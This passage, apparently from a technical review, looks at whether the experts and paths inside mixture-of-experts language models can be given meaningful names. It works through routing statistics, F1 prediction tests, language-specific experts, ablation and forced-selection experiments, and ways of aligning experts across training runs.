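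The 16.6 figure is less reliable, because it assumes the clusters are equally large. If five of them held 70 per cent of the features, 20 random features would occupy only about 10.4 clusters, slightly fewer than the experts' features do. The features behind an expert would then be no more alike than random ones, which would support the superposed hypothesis. One could get a better figure by randomly reassigning the selected features to the experts many times and counting the clusters each time.

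A more serious problem is that the count gives all 20 features equal weight. One feature could account for most of an expert's selections and the other 19 for a handful each. The expert's features could still span 11 clusters, even though a name with one theme would cover most of its selections.

Assigning each feature to at most one expert, which the team did to isolate what distinguishes the experts from each other, may also raise the count. If three experts all respond to medical terms, for example, each keeps only some of the medical features, and less closely related features fill the remaining places. Repeating the count without this restriction would show how much it affects the result.

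The autoencoder's features capture much, but not all, of what drives the router, and they capture less in some layers than in others. Classifiers that used these features predicted the router's choices in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with a score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reproduced the model's activity least accurately, they scored 0.44, while classifiers that used the same number of raw neurons scored 0.56. The features may be incomplete partly because the autoencoder reads the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards.

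A coarser test doesn't need the autoencoder. Lasy and colleagues applied the 2024 Mixtral analysis to gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources such as scientific papers, code and legal text. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's load by that source's share of all the text. This ratio would be 5 for Spanish in the example above (10 per cent divided by 2 per cent). A few experts had a high ratio for one source, but most ratios were close to 1.

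This agrees with what Mixtral's developers found and makes it unlikely that many experts specialise in one kind of source. It is weaker evidence that an expert's features are unrelated, because an expert that only closed brackets could also have ratios near 1 for many sources if they all used brackets.

### Experts for small tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, rather than in broad domains or in simply processing particular words. In OLMoE, for example, they name one expert for closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and another for chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open model, responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

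If this is right, some of the variety that Lasy and colleagues found could be superficial. They grouped features by the meaning of their descriptions, so an expert that completes abbreviations in law, chemistry and games might have features in three clusters while performing one task. They acknowledge that experts may group inputs that need similar processing, but leave the question open. A common task is harder to see when the features are about bruises and diodes.

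Herbst and colleagues support their view by scoring the words each expert promotes in the same way that they scored the tokens it receives. In late layers, the experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 vocabulary clusters than with ten. Finer clusters tend to give higher scores anyway, because merging categories can't increase the difference between an expert's mix and the layer's average. The size of the gap is still informative, because an expert devoted to a broad domain would already look specialised with ten clusters.

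They also found that single neurons inside experts often correspond to one concept, more so than neurons in models without experts. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, the best single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model often identified a concept almost as well as 64 neurons did. But this doesn't make an expert easy to name, because the same expert could have one neuron for injuries and another for resistors.

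A further experiment tested the names of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences. Given only an expert's name, a language model wrote 20 test cases for it, each with a trigger word that should select that expert. The router consistently selected the expert in these cases, and left it out 80 per cent of the time for sentences written for other experts.

The matching sentences are good evidence that the names identify real triggers. The other figure, 80 per cent, is less impressive than it sounds, because OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts for each token and so leaves out an average expert 87.5 per cent of the time. If the team measured selection at the trigger word, as the design suggests, the figure doesn't show that the experts do little besides the named task. The Spanish expert from the example would score about as well, because the router would select it for nearly every Spanish sentence and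 leave it out for 83 per cent of other tokens.

### Experts for particular languages

Language-specific experts are among the best-supported examples of specialists. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how four models route translations of the same sentences. The routing differed most from English in the early and late layers and least in the middle ones, at least for languages the models handled well. So it makes more sense to look for a Spanish expert in the early or late layers than in the middle ones.

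To find specialists, Bandarkar and colleagues subtract an expert's selection rate on ordinary text from its rate on text in the language of interest. The differences were close to zero for most experts and large for a few. The Spanish expert in the example would score about 0.73, well above the threshold of 0.3 they used in one plot. This is a sound way to find experts that respond to a language, but it does not show what else those experts are selected for.

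Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, go further and call some experts "language-exclusive". If $p_\ell$ is the rate at which the router selects an expert for tokens in language $\ell$, they calculate

$$W_\ell = \frac{p_\ell}{\sum_{\ell'} p_{\ell'}}$$

and call the expert exclusive to the language if $W_\ell$ exceeds a threshold. This gives each language equal weight, however common it is. Suppose that the Spanish expert's other tokens are mostly computer code, and that the router selects it for 2 per cent of tokens in each of nine other languages. Its score for Spanish is then 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.18), or 0.83. It could count as exclusive to Spanish although nine tenths of its load is something else.

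When Chen and colleagues prevented the router from selecting the Swahili experts in the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model's accuracy on maths problems in Swahili fell from 54.8 to 6.8 per cent. For Spanish it only fell from 92.8 to 92.4. Blocking one language's experts lowered accuracy in the other languages by about one percentage point on average. The experts labelled Swahili therefore do something important for Swahili that the other languages mostly don't need. But the questions were all mathematical, so the experiment can't show whether the same experts also handle code or medical text.

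Lasy and colleagues similarly object that finding that an expert is used for a language doesn't show that it is used for nothing else. They expect that on a broader range of text, Spanish would be a small part of what a Spanish expert is used for. This is plausible, but they don't measure it for any particular expert.

### The same few experts for every subject

Names based on frequency are also weak because the most frequent expert for one subject may be the most frequent for all the others. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for such experts in three models, using exam questions from 57 subjects grouped into nine areas. Within each layer, they kept experts that ranked near the top in more than 80 per cent of the areas, then chose those with the best combination of high and steady ranks. They call these experts a "standing committee".

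The committees had one to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 per cent of the router's total weight. In layer 8 of OLMoE, two experts received 29.7 per cent. An analyst who used selection frequency to look for a physics expert in these layers would probably find a committee member, and would find the same one when looking for a law expert.

However, the team measured routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for example with "Answer:". The overlap may therefore reflect how a model prepares to answer more than how it processes physics or law. A router could spread its load evenly over a whole text and still send nearly all final tokens to the same few experts.

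The committee members seem to matter. Blocking the committee in any one of the three layers highlighted in the paper reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the model often gave no answer. The team acknowledges that it didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

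The paper also suggests that the committee acts as a "reasoning controller", because words like "Which" and "Suppose" repeatedly go to the same members. But those members also receive many instances of "the" and "in". "Question words and common function words" would be a safer name because it is closer to what the team observed.

### Naming paths instead of experts

The sequence of experts that a token visits across layers may be easier to name than any single expert. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that individual experts mix unrelated meanings but that paths through several layers mostly don't. They recorded the top-ranked expert in each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 500 colons. Colons in Python code, in clock times and before lists followed visibly different paths.

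They then collected paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens that shared a whole path often had similar meanings. One group contained words for "overseas" in English and Chinese, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

Some of this tidiness follows from the number of paths. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and any sorting into that many groups tends to produce narrow ones. Purity is easy to achieve with many rules for the same reason.

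A second analysis helps to separate the two explanations. Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into the part that the router can read and the part that it can't, and used each part to group tokens across the same nine layers. An automatic check rated at least 95 per cent of the groups interpretable in both cases, so interpretability doesn't distinguish the two parts. But ten tokens sampled from a group based on the unreadable part were nearly always the same word (1.1 distinct tokens on average), while ten from a group based on the readable part included 4.3 distinct tokens on average. This supports the claim that routing brings together different words with related meanings, though the groups came from a clustering method and weren't actual expert paths.

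Routing also seems to depend on meaning in context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, 86 per cent of the experts selected for the word "bank" differed between text about rivers and text about finance. The few shared experts dealt mainly with grammatical words.

The drawback of naming paths is that each name covers very little. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), who also steer tokens along such paths, found in *What MoE Routing Controls* that religious words shared a layer's top expert about 47 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for generic words. If the layers were independent, only about one religious word in 900 would follow the most common expert through nine layers. The layers aren't independent, so the true figure is probably higher, but a complete description of a theme would still need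 many paths. Path names also don't tell an engineer what a particular expert is for.

### Predicting selections from a name

The most direct way to test a name is to give it to a person or a language model and ask them to predict when the router selects the expert on new text. Two kinds of error matter. Precision is the share of predicted selections that are right, and recall is the share of actual selections that the name predicts. The F1 score combines them:

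$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For the Spanish expert, the name "Spanish text" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.10, for an F1 score of 0.18. Predicting that the router always selects the expert would give a higher F1 score, 0.31.

Lasy and colleagues designed *RouterInterp* to improve recall by using longer descriptions with several themes. For each expert, the method gives a language model examples of 45 features. The examples for each feature include passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and passages where the feature is active but the router doesn't select the expert. The language model merges similar patterns and keeps the others separate.

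A second language model then reads the description and judges 100 new passages. In 15 of them the router selected the expert at least once, and the highlighted words are those that went to it. In the other 85 it never selected the expert, and the highlighted words are random. The average F1 scores over the tested layers were:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |
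| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Most frequent words | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The word-count method predicts a selection whenever a highlighted word is among the 100 words that most often go to the expert. It barely beats always predicting "selected", which scores 0.26 on this test.

Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but their test was easier. It had ten positive and ten negative examples for each expert. If a share $p$ of the examples is positive, always answering "selected" has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 for a balanced test and 0.26 for one with 15 per cent positives. Lasy and colleagues add that the earlier test used positive examples where the expert contributed most strongly, and that its instructions allowed a rough match.

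Choosing strong examples can matter more than the balance. Suppose the Spanish expert contributes most strongly to Spanish text, so all ten positive examples are Spanish. The name "Spanish text" would then get a nearly perfect score. If the ten were instead drawn at random from everything the expert receives, the name would match only one on average. Both results are correct, but only the random examples test whether the name covers all of the expert's inputs.

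When Lasy and colleagues applied the method of Herbst and colleagues to OLMoE under their own conditions, 19 per cent of the experts scored exactly zero because the descriptions were too narrow, as one would expect of names based on the strongest cases. Descriptions based on whole passages, without the autoencoder, were instead too general, with a recall of 0.81 on gpt-oss-20b but a precision of only 0.30.

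These passage-based descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.42. They are probably the fairest comparison for *RouterInterp*, since they too could be as long as the data required. On that comparison, using features raises the score to 0.49, a useful gain but a smaller one than the comparison with word counts suggests. Longer descriptions also bring diminishing returns. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to a description but raised its score by only 0.03.

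Even the best descriptions are incomplete. One version of *RouterInterp* had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64 on gpt-oss-20b. Out of 100 passages, it would flag roughly 20, about ten of them correctly, and miss about five others that it should have flagged.

The test may also be easier than predicting selections in ordinary text, because the router never selects the expert in the negative passages. If selections were independent, an expert that receives an eighth of all tokens would be absent from only 7 per cent of 20-token passages, so the negative passages may be unusually unlike the positive ones. Asking the judge to tell selected words from their neighbours in the same passage would be a harder test.

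### What people make of the names

Language models do most of the scoring in this work, but Lasy and colleagues also checked whether people find the names clear. For 150 passages covering 25 experts, two people and the language model each judged whether the passage matched the expert's description. The two people agreed with each other on 81 per cent of passages, and people agreed with the language model on 86 per cent.

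Since most passages don't match, two people who often answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between people and the language model, so the language model is a reasonable substitute for a person on this task. But two people given the same description disagreed about one passage in five, so the descriptions leave considerable room for interpretation.

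This experiment tests whether people can apply a description, not whether they find the expert intuitive. An odd-one-out test comes closer to measuring intuitiveness. Researchers have used a version of it for topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. People try to spot an intruder among several words from one group. For an expert, researchers could show people five passages in which the router selected it and one in which it didn't, without giving the expert a name. If people find the intruder no more than one time in six, the rate expected from guessing, they don't perceive a common theme.

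An expert for injuries, code, brand names and diodes could have an accurate description and still fail this test, because five random passages would have little in common. The Spanish expert would pass easily on the passages where it contributes most strongly, but would probably fail on a random sample of all the passages it is selected for. The choice of examples matters as much here as it does for prediction.

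### Names on new data

What an expert mostly does, and therefore how well its name fits, also depends on the text it is given. Suppose the Spanish expert keeps the same selection rates, 90 per cent for Spanish and 17 per cent for everything else, but the analyst uses a collection that is 80 per cent Spanish. Spanish then makes up 96 per cent of the expert's load instead of 10 per cent, and the F1 score of the name "Spanish text" rises from 0.18 to 0.93.

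Selection rates can also change, since the router responds to context. Herbst and colleagues advise treating names as tentative and checking them on text unlike the text that produced them. Direct tests of this kind are scarce, but the work on standing committees offers some relevant evidence. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees that received a large share of the router's weight.

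The members were mostly different, however. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists both results, 32 experts were committee members for the exam questions, and only eight of them were also members for the web text. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member, so there is some continuity. But an analyst who had labelled those 32 experts the model's general-purpose core would have had to withdraw the label from 24 of them. The web texts differed from the exam questions in language, length and format, and probably in how they ended, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

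## Does the selected rule do what its name says?

Imagine a network that adds or subtracts two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Its input includes a code, $c$, which is 1 for addition and −1 for subtraction. The selector reads the code and picks one of two rules. On 2,000 problems, its picks have no exceptions:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1,000 | 0 |
| Subtraction | 0 | 1,000 |

Rule A and Rule B both receive the code $c$, and in this network both have learned to compute $x + cy$, although an analyst would naturally name them "add" and "subtract". Given 7 and 2, either rule returns 9 when the code is 1 and 5 when it is −1, so exchanging the rules wouldn't change any answer.

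Now take another network, whose rules ignore the code. Rule A computes $x + y$ and Rule B computes $x - y$. This single-operation network gives the same answers as the code-reading network and has the same selection table. The two differ only when an experimenter overrides the selector, as in these results for 7 + 2:

| | Rule A (the selector's choice) | Rule B (forced) |
|---|---|---|
| Code-reading network | 9 | 9 |
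| Single-operation network | 9 | 5 |

Training could plausibly produce the code-reading network. Early on, the selector sends both operations to both rules, so each rule has to read the code to get its answers right. Once the selector has separated the operations, Rule A receives only additions, but keeping the ability to subtract does not increase the training error.

The digit network that Didolkar and colleagues trained could be of either kind if its action networks had access to the operation code. Their coordinate task avoids this ambiguity because the choice of rule is the action network's only information about the operation. If the selector picks a rule only for X additions and the answers are accurate, that rule must add, at least for the points it receives.

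### Why more selection data doesn't help

The counterexample in Proposition 5 of *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, in which a shared path does all the computation and the experts do none, holds for any finite set of operations whose results are vectors of the same kind. Collecting more answers and selections therefore can't show where a network performs an operation.

The proposition also gives the score of such a model under forced selection. Let $I$ be the requested operation, $S$ the current state and $J$ the expert that the experimenter forces. The output remains $F_I(S)$, the result of the requested operation. The forced expert therefore seems to do its own job only when the two operations happen to give the same result, which has probability

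$$P\big(F_I(S) = F_J(S)\big).$$

If the experimenter picks $J$ at random from $K$ experts and no two operations ever agree, experts with no effect would score $1/K$. With four experts, that is 25 per cent, so a score of 25 per cent doesn't mean that the experts work a quarter of the time.

### Ablation, forced selection and swapping

Ablation removes a rule's contribution and measures how much worse the network does. This can show that the network depends on the rule, but it is weak evidence about what the rule does. Setting Rule A's output to zero makes additions fail in both invented networks, while subtractions still work. We would expect this pattern from an addition rule, but Rule A in the code-reading network can subtract as well as it can add.

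The result also depends on what takes the rule's place. If the experimenter blocks Rule A and the selector falls back on Rule B, the code-reading network still adds correctly, but the single-operation network subtracts. In a mixture-of-experts model, when an expert is blocked, the next-ranked one takes its place, whereas setting the expert's output to zero replaces it with nothing. Researchers call both methods ablation, so it is worth checking which one a paper used.

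Redundancy can hide what a rule does. Suppose a router sends every addition to two identical experts, and the model averages their outputs. If the averaging weights are rescaled after a removal, removing either expert alone changes nothing, but removing both leaves the model unable to add. An experimenter who tested one expert at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Unnatural inputs can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an expert adds the same vector to every token it receives, and later layers have adjusted to this. Setting the expert's output to zero gives those layers hidden states unlike any in training, and the resulting damage could make the expert look important for whatever task the experimenter is testing. Replacing the output with its average over many tokens avoids this problem. Here the replacement would change nothing, which is the right result because the expert's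 output carries no information about the token.

Forced selection is more informative because it tests a specific prediction. If Rule B subtracts, forcing it on 7 + 2 should give 5, not just any wrong answer. Outputs that match subtraction on many inputs are hard to explain any other way.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. A rule that has only ever met the code for addition could have learned

$$x + y + 10(1 - c),$$

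which is simply $x + y$ whenever $c$ is 1. If an experimenter forces this rule on a subtraction, it returns 29 for 7 and 2. The rule does add in every case that the selector gives it, but the experiment has taken it outside those cases.

Swapping exchanges the actions of two rules and leaves the selector unchanged. In a network with two rules and one step, this is the same as forcing the other rule on every input. Over several steps it is a harsher test, since each wrong result becomes the input to the next selection. If both names are right, the errors should still be predictable in detail, with each addition becoming a subtraction and vice versa.

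Neural Production Systems suit such experiments because the choice of contextual slot doesn't depend on the rule. An experimenter who keeps the random noise fixed can therefore force a different rule without changing which two objects interact.

Forcing the network to apply a particular rule could answer several questions that the selection tables leave open. In the arithmetic network with five rules, forcing Rule 4 on the Y additions that went to Rule 5 would show whether Rule 4 duplicates Rule 5. The selector also picked Rule 2 for 195 cases that weren't X subtractions, and forcing the expected rule in those cases would show whether the unexpected selections reduced accuracy.

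For the stacked blocks, the experimenter could apply each of the two ordinary rules to the same falling block. If both predict the same motion, "falling" and "sliding" would be the wrong names for them, even if the selector uses them differently. The parallel algorithm makes this test easy because it chooses which slots to update before it picks a rule for each.

### Models that learned the right labels

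*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* applies forced selection to small trained Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each model reads a number from 0 to 30 and a series of operations, and predicts the number after each operation. The four operations are add 1, add 7, double, and triple then add 5. All results are remainders after division by 31. The models have four layers that share one set of four experts, and each layer picks one expert per token.

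In one version, training also rewarded every layer for picking the expert assigned to the requested operation. The routers learned to do this perfectly, so a selection table for these models would have no exceptions. But the table would not show whether the models could discover these assignments on their own, because the researchers supplied the labels.

The researchers then forced each of the four experts in turn, in all four layers at once, while the input still requested the original operation. They counted a success if the model gave the result of the forced expert's operation. An expert with no influence would succeed about 27 per cent of the time, rather than 25, because different operations sometimes give the same result (7 + 7 and 2 × 7 are both 14).

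The outcome depended on how many sequences the model had trained on. One of the four forced experts is always the one that the model would have picked anyway, so it is possible to work out the success rate for that expert separately:

| Training sequences | Wrong final answers | Success, all experts | Success, expert already chosen | Success, other experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96% | 37% | 46% | 34% |
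| 256 | 0.1% | 81% | 100% | 75% |
| 16,384 | 0% | 95% | 100% | 93% |

The figure of 37 per cent is weak evidence that correct labels are a poor guide to what experts do, because the model with 64 training sequences could hardly do the task. Even when it received the correct preceding numbers, it performed the requested operation correctly only 46 per cent of the time, so its experts had no reliable operations for the labels to match.

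The models with 256 training sequences are a fairer test. Their answers were almost always right and their selections matched the labels every time, yet in a quarter of cases, forcing a different expert didn't produce that expert's operation. With 16,384 sequences, the labels were much more accurate but not perfect. In those models, the forced experts usually overrode the request in the input, so they weren't idle, unlike the experts in Proposition 5.

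However, this effect came from forcing the expert in all four layers together. When the researchers forced an expert in only one layer, the success rate was between 27 and 29 per cent, about what they would get if the expert had no influence. The choices in the other three layers and the request itself evidently outweighed the change. It is therefore reasonable to call one of these experts "double" if the name refers to using it in every layer, but using it in one layer does not double a number.

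The effect also varied with context. If an expert triples a number and adds 5, it should give the same result for 12 whatever came before it. In the models trained on 16,384 sequences, forcing an expert gave the same result in every tested context for only about a fifth of the 124 combinations of a number and an operation. Most of the exceptions must have been rare, given the 95 per cent success rate.

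In a further version, the researchers trained the models directly on forced selection, with the correct result of the forced operation as an extra target, and success reached 100 per cent. To test whether the experts had learned general operations, they trained new models the same way but left out 16 of the 124 combinations. For example, the training data never included 7 doubled, though it included 7 in other roles and other numbers doubled.

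Forcing an expert gave the correct result for every combination that had appeared in training, but for only 0.2 per cent of the missing ones. Guessing would have been right about 3 per cent of the time. Models trained on all the combinations got both groups right, so the missing ones weren't unusually hard. The expert labelled "double" seems to have been part of a memorised table of answers, although the paper says the results don't identify the mechanism.

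The experts weren't the only cause of the failures, since the models also failed on these combinations without forced selection. The gap remained when the researchers used 97 or 251 numbers instead of 31. A forced-selection test on familiar cases can therefore confirm a name that is wrong for unfamiliar ones.

Finally, models trained with neither kind of extra supervision also solved the task, but their selections barely followed the operations. Even under the most favourable matching of experts to operations in each layer, the selected expert matched the operation in only 33 to 38 per cent of cases. Replacing one expert at one position with a random alternative raised the rate of wrong final answers by only 2 to 4 percentage points, or by 11 to 14 points in models with separate experts for each layer. The labels produced the close correspondence between experts and operations, which the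 task didn't require.

### Are frequently selected experts important?

To shrink a mixture-of-experts model, engineers often delete the experts it selects least, assuming that these matter least. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption on the open models OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The researchers examined four statistics for each expert: how often the router selects it, its average weight when selected, the average size of its activity, and how much that activity varies. At 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by one of these statistics. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero, measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, and did the same for the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic is a good guide to an expert's importance, removing the top-ranked expert should usually worsen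 the prediction more.

Four statistics, five layers and three models gave 60 such tests. None met the paper's standard, which required a result to pass a strict significance threshold and be confirmed by a second test that makes fewer assumptions. The average difference in damage was always below 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the top-ranked expert mattered more at no more than 59 per cent of positions, compared with 50 per cent for a useless statistic.

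To check that their method could detect a real effect, Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by the weight the router gave them at that token. This ranking predicted importance in one of 15 tests, in the last layer of OLMoE, with an effect of 0.231 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.37).

The contrast with the 60 other tests is weaker than it sounds. For variation in activity in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the interval was almost the same, from 0.08 to 0.36. That result passed the main threshold but was rejected because it failed the second test. Each test also used only 200 positions, so small effects could have been missed. The audit gives good reason not to rely on any of these statistics, but it doesn't show that they contain no information.

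A further experiment on OLMoE suggests why deleting rarely selected experts often works anyway. Removing seven of a token's eight experts, starting with those with the largest weights, from any one of the tested layers between the first and tenth inclusive raised the average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats, or about 9 per cent in perplexity. The same removal in the last layer raised perplexity by 54 per cent. If removing almost any expert from an early layer has little effect on the prediction for a given token, most methods of choosing which experts to delete will seem to work.

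These results show how important the experts are, not what they do. An expert named for completing chemical suffixes might do exactly that and still be dispensable because other parts of the model can do the same, while an essential expert might have no function that anyone could describe.

The audit also measured only the prediction at the position where the expert was removed, so it would miss information that an expert stores for use later in the text. Its result doesn't conflict with the finding that blocking a whole group of Swahili experts ruins a model's Swahili, because removing one of several similar experts is a different experiment from removing all of them.

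In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) report a related result for a system that chooses among separate language models instead of experts inside one model. The system learns which of ten models to consult and in what order. The models it consulted most were often not the most important ones.

But "important" has a narrower meaning here. Ghosh and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in the representation of a model's output would affect the system's choice of that model. A model could score highly on this measure and contribute little to the final answer. The result shows that frequency is a poor guide to what drives the selector, but it doesn't show what each model does once selected.

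### Forcing a token onto a path

Some forced-selection experiments on large models have had striking effects. Athmaram and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of 48 layers. To find the path for a concept, they took the expert in each layer that most often ranked first for a few example words, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion. They then forced other tokens onto this path by adding a constant to the scores of its experts. Since the paths come from selection statistics, this directly tests whether names based on such statistics predict effects.

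In one experiment, the model was completing Python code after a colon that introduces a type, as in `total: float`. The researchers forced it onto the path for colons in clock times, and the share of digits in its output rose from 0.09 to 0.79. Forcing a random path instead lowered the share to 0.02, so the increase depended on which path was forced.

"Clock time" may still be the wrong name for it. The published example outputs are mostly strings like "188108824081", and none looks like a time of day. In a similar experiment on OLMoE, only four of 40 outputs began with a valid time. "Digits after a colon" would describe the effect better, although the selections that defined the path all came from clock times.

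Part of the effect came from the model's own earlier output, since a few digits in the text make more digits likely without further intervention. Forcing the path for the first token alone raised the share of digits to 0.21, and forcing it for the first four raised it to 0.60.

For religion, the team built the path from Chinese words and tested it on English ones, so that it couldn't succeed by repeating the words that defined it. English religious words were seven times as likely as with a random path, and those on a list the team had set aside for checking were twelve times as likely. But the probability was still below 1 per cent, and the model's text hardly changed. The path for money made words about money 3.6 times as likely, but they made up only about 1 per cent of the text, no more than with a random path.

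Other paths matched their names less well. Of the nine paths, those named for religion and money had strong effects, and the one named for law had a weak effect. The paths for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Forcing the nature path made words about nature less likely and words about religion more likely. All nine paths came from the same procedure, so an analyst who had only the selection statistics would have been equally justified in naming any of them.

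The intervention was also unnaturally strong. An expert that the model ranks first normally gets a weight of about 0.42, but the forced experts got about 0.96. The team therefore repeated the religion experiment with lower weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the path still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as with no intervention, though the result for the second list of words was no longer significant. At 0.125, which is an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

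Random experts at the same weights didn't raise the probability of religious words, so the identity of the expert matters. But a plain selection table omits the weights, and only large weights had any effect in this experiment.

Forcing a path shows what its experts can do, but the model may not rely on them for that purpose when no path is forced. Athmaram and colleagues tested this by removing one expert that the model had selected naturally and comparing the effect with that of removing a similar expert from outside the path. For religion, removing the expert on the path lowered the chance of a religious word by 0.26 percentage points more, but the interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so it included zero. For clock times there was no detectable difference either, but the model already gave a digit a probability of 99.98 per cent, so the test had little chance of finding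 a difference.

These null results are hard to interpret because removing one expert from one layer leaves the rest of the path in place. Removing the whole path would be a better test of whether the model depends on it.

Results from other models were mixed. Compared with a random path, the religion path made religious words 3.2 times as likely in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE, but it didn't work in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The models weight experts differently, so adding the same constant is a stronger intervention in some than in others. In OLMoE, forcing the clock-time path produced no extra digits until the team rescaled the weights to keep their usual total. The share of digits then rose from 0.04 to 0.28.

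### Earlier disputes about explanations

Researchers have argued before about whether a visible choice inside a network explains what the network does. Attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each word of its input, were once a popular way to explain its decisions. Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), where, according to Engmann and colleagues, they found that the weights didn't predict the effect of changing the corresponding inputs.

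Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input after training, so the altered weights didn't belong to any model that training had produced. A similar objection applies to forced selection, which can combine a rule with inputs it would never normally receive.

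Neural module networks are an even closer precedent. They answer a question by combining small networks, with names such as "find" and "count", in an order based on the question's structure. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) checked whether the modules' intermediate outputs matched their names and found that they often didn't, even when the final answer was right. For example, a module that should locate certain objects might select the wrong ones, and later modules might correct for the error.

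Training the modules on correct intermediate outputs as well as final answers, and restricting what each module could compute, made their behavior match their names much more closely, with little loss of accuracy. The experiments with four operations and 31 numbers are consistent with this, since forced selection worked best in the models that had trained on its results.

According to Engmann and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues argue more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that a claim meant to apply beyond the observed cases needs evidence from interventions, not just correlations. The argument relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates what tends to occur together, what happens when someone changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different.

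A selection table belongs to the lowest level of this hierarchy. Forcing the network to select a rule across many inputs supports middle-level claims about what the rule does on average. The highest level is usually out of reach in fields such as medicine, because no one can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But an experimenter can rerun a neural network on the same input, with the same random noise, and change only the rule.

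## Would another training run find the same rules?

Rule numbers don't correspond between training runs, because which rule learns which operation depends on the random starting values. *Guided by the Experts* (2025) analyses how the numbering arises in an idealised mixture of experts that learns to imitate another mixture. For each expert in the imitated mixture, the learning expert that happens to resemble it most at the start learns its function, while the other learning experts' resemblance to it stays small.

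### Lining up two runs

To compare two runs, a researcher first has to pair up their rules. One way is to give both networks the same inputs and count how often the first picks rule $i$ while the second picks rule $j$. Here is an invented example with 300 inputs:

| | Run 2, Rule 1 | Run 2, Rule 2 | Run 2, Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, Rule 1 | 4 | 92 | 4 |
| Run 1, Rule 2 | 5 | 3 | 92 |
| Run 1, Rule 3 | 90 | 6 | 4 |

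The two runs pick the same rule number for only 11 inputs. But if Rules 1, 2 and 3 of the first run are paired with Rules 2, 3 and 1 of the second, their choices match on 274 inputs, or 91 per cent. All six possible pairings can be tried when there are three rules. For 64 rules there are about $10^{89}$, too many to try, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of rules.

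Comparing the two runs' selection tables is a weaker test. Suppose each run divides the additions evenly between two rules, one run by the size of the numbers and the other by whether they are odd or even. The selection tables would be identical, even though the runs group the additions differently.

A researcher can also pair experts by their parameters. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) calculated the distance between every expert in one network and every expert in the other, using either the router's weights or the experts' own, and chose the pairing with the smallest total distance. In image classifiers with four experts, they ranked all 24 pairings by how well the two networks blended afterwards. The pairings their methods chose ranked between second and fifth on average.

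This worked under favourable conditions. The networks shared the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the newly trained mixture-of-experts layers. Networks trained separately from the start can represent the same information in different coordinates. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of models, training determines the internal representations only up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation. Two experts from separate runs could therefore behave the same way even if their weights look unrelated, so comparing their behaviour is safer than comparing their weights.

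### Splits, merges and other divisions

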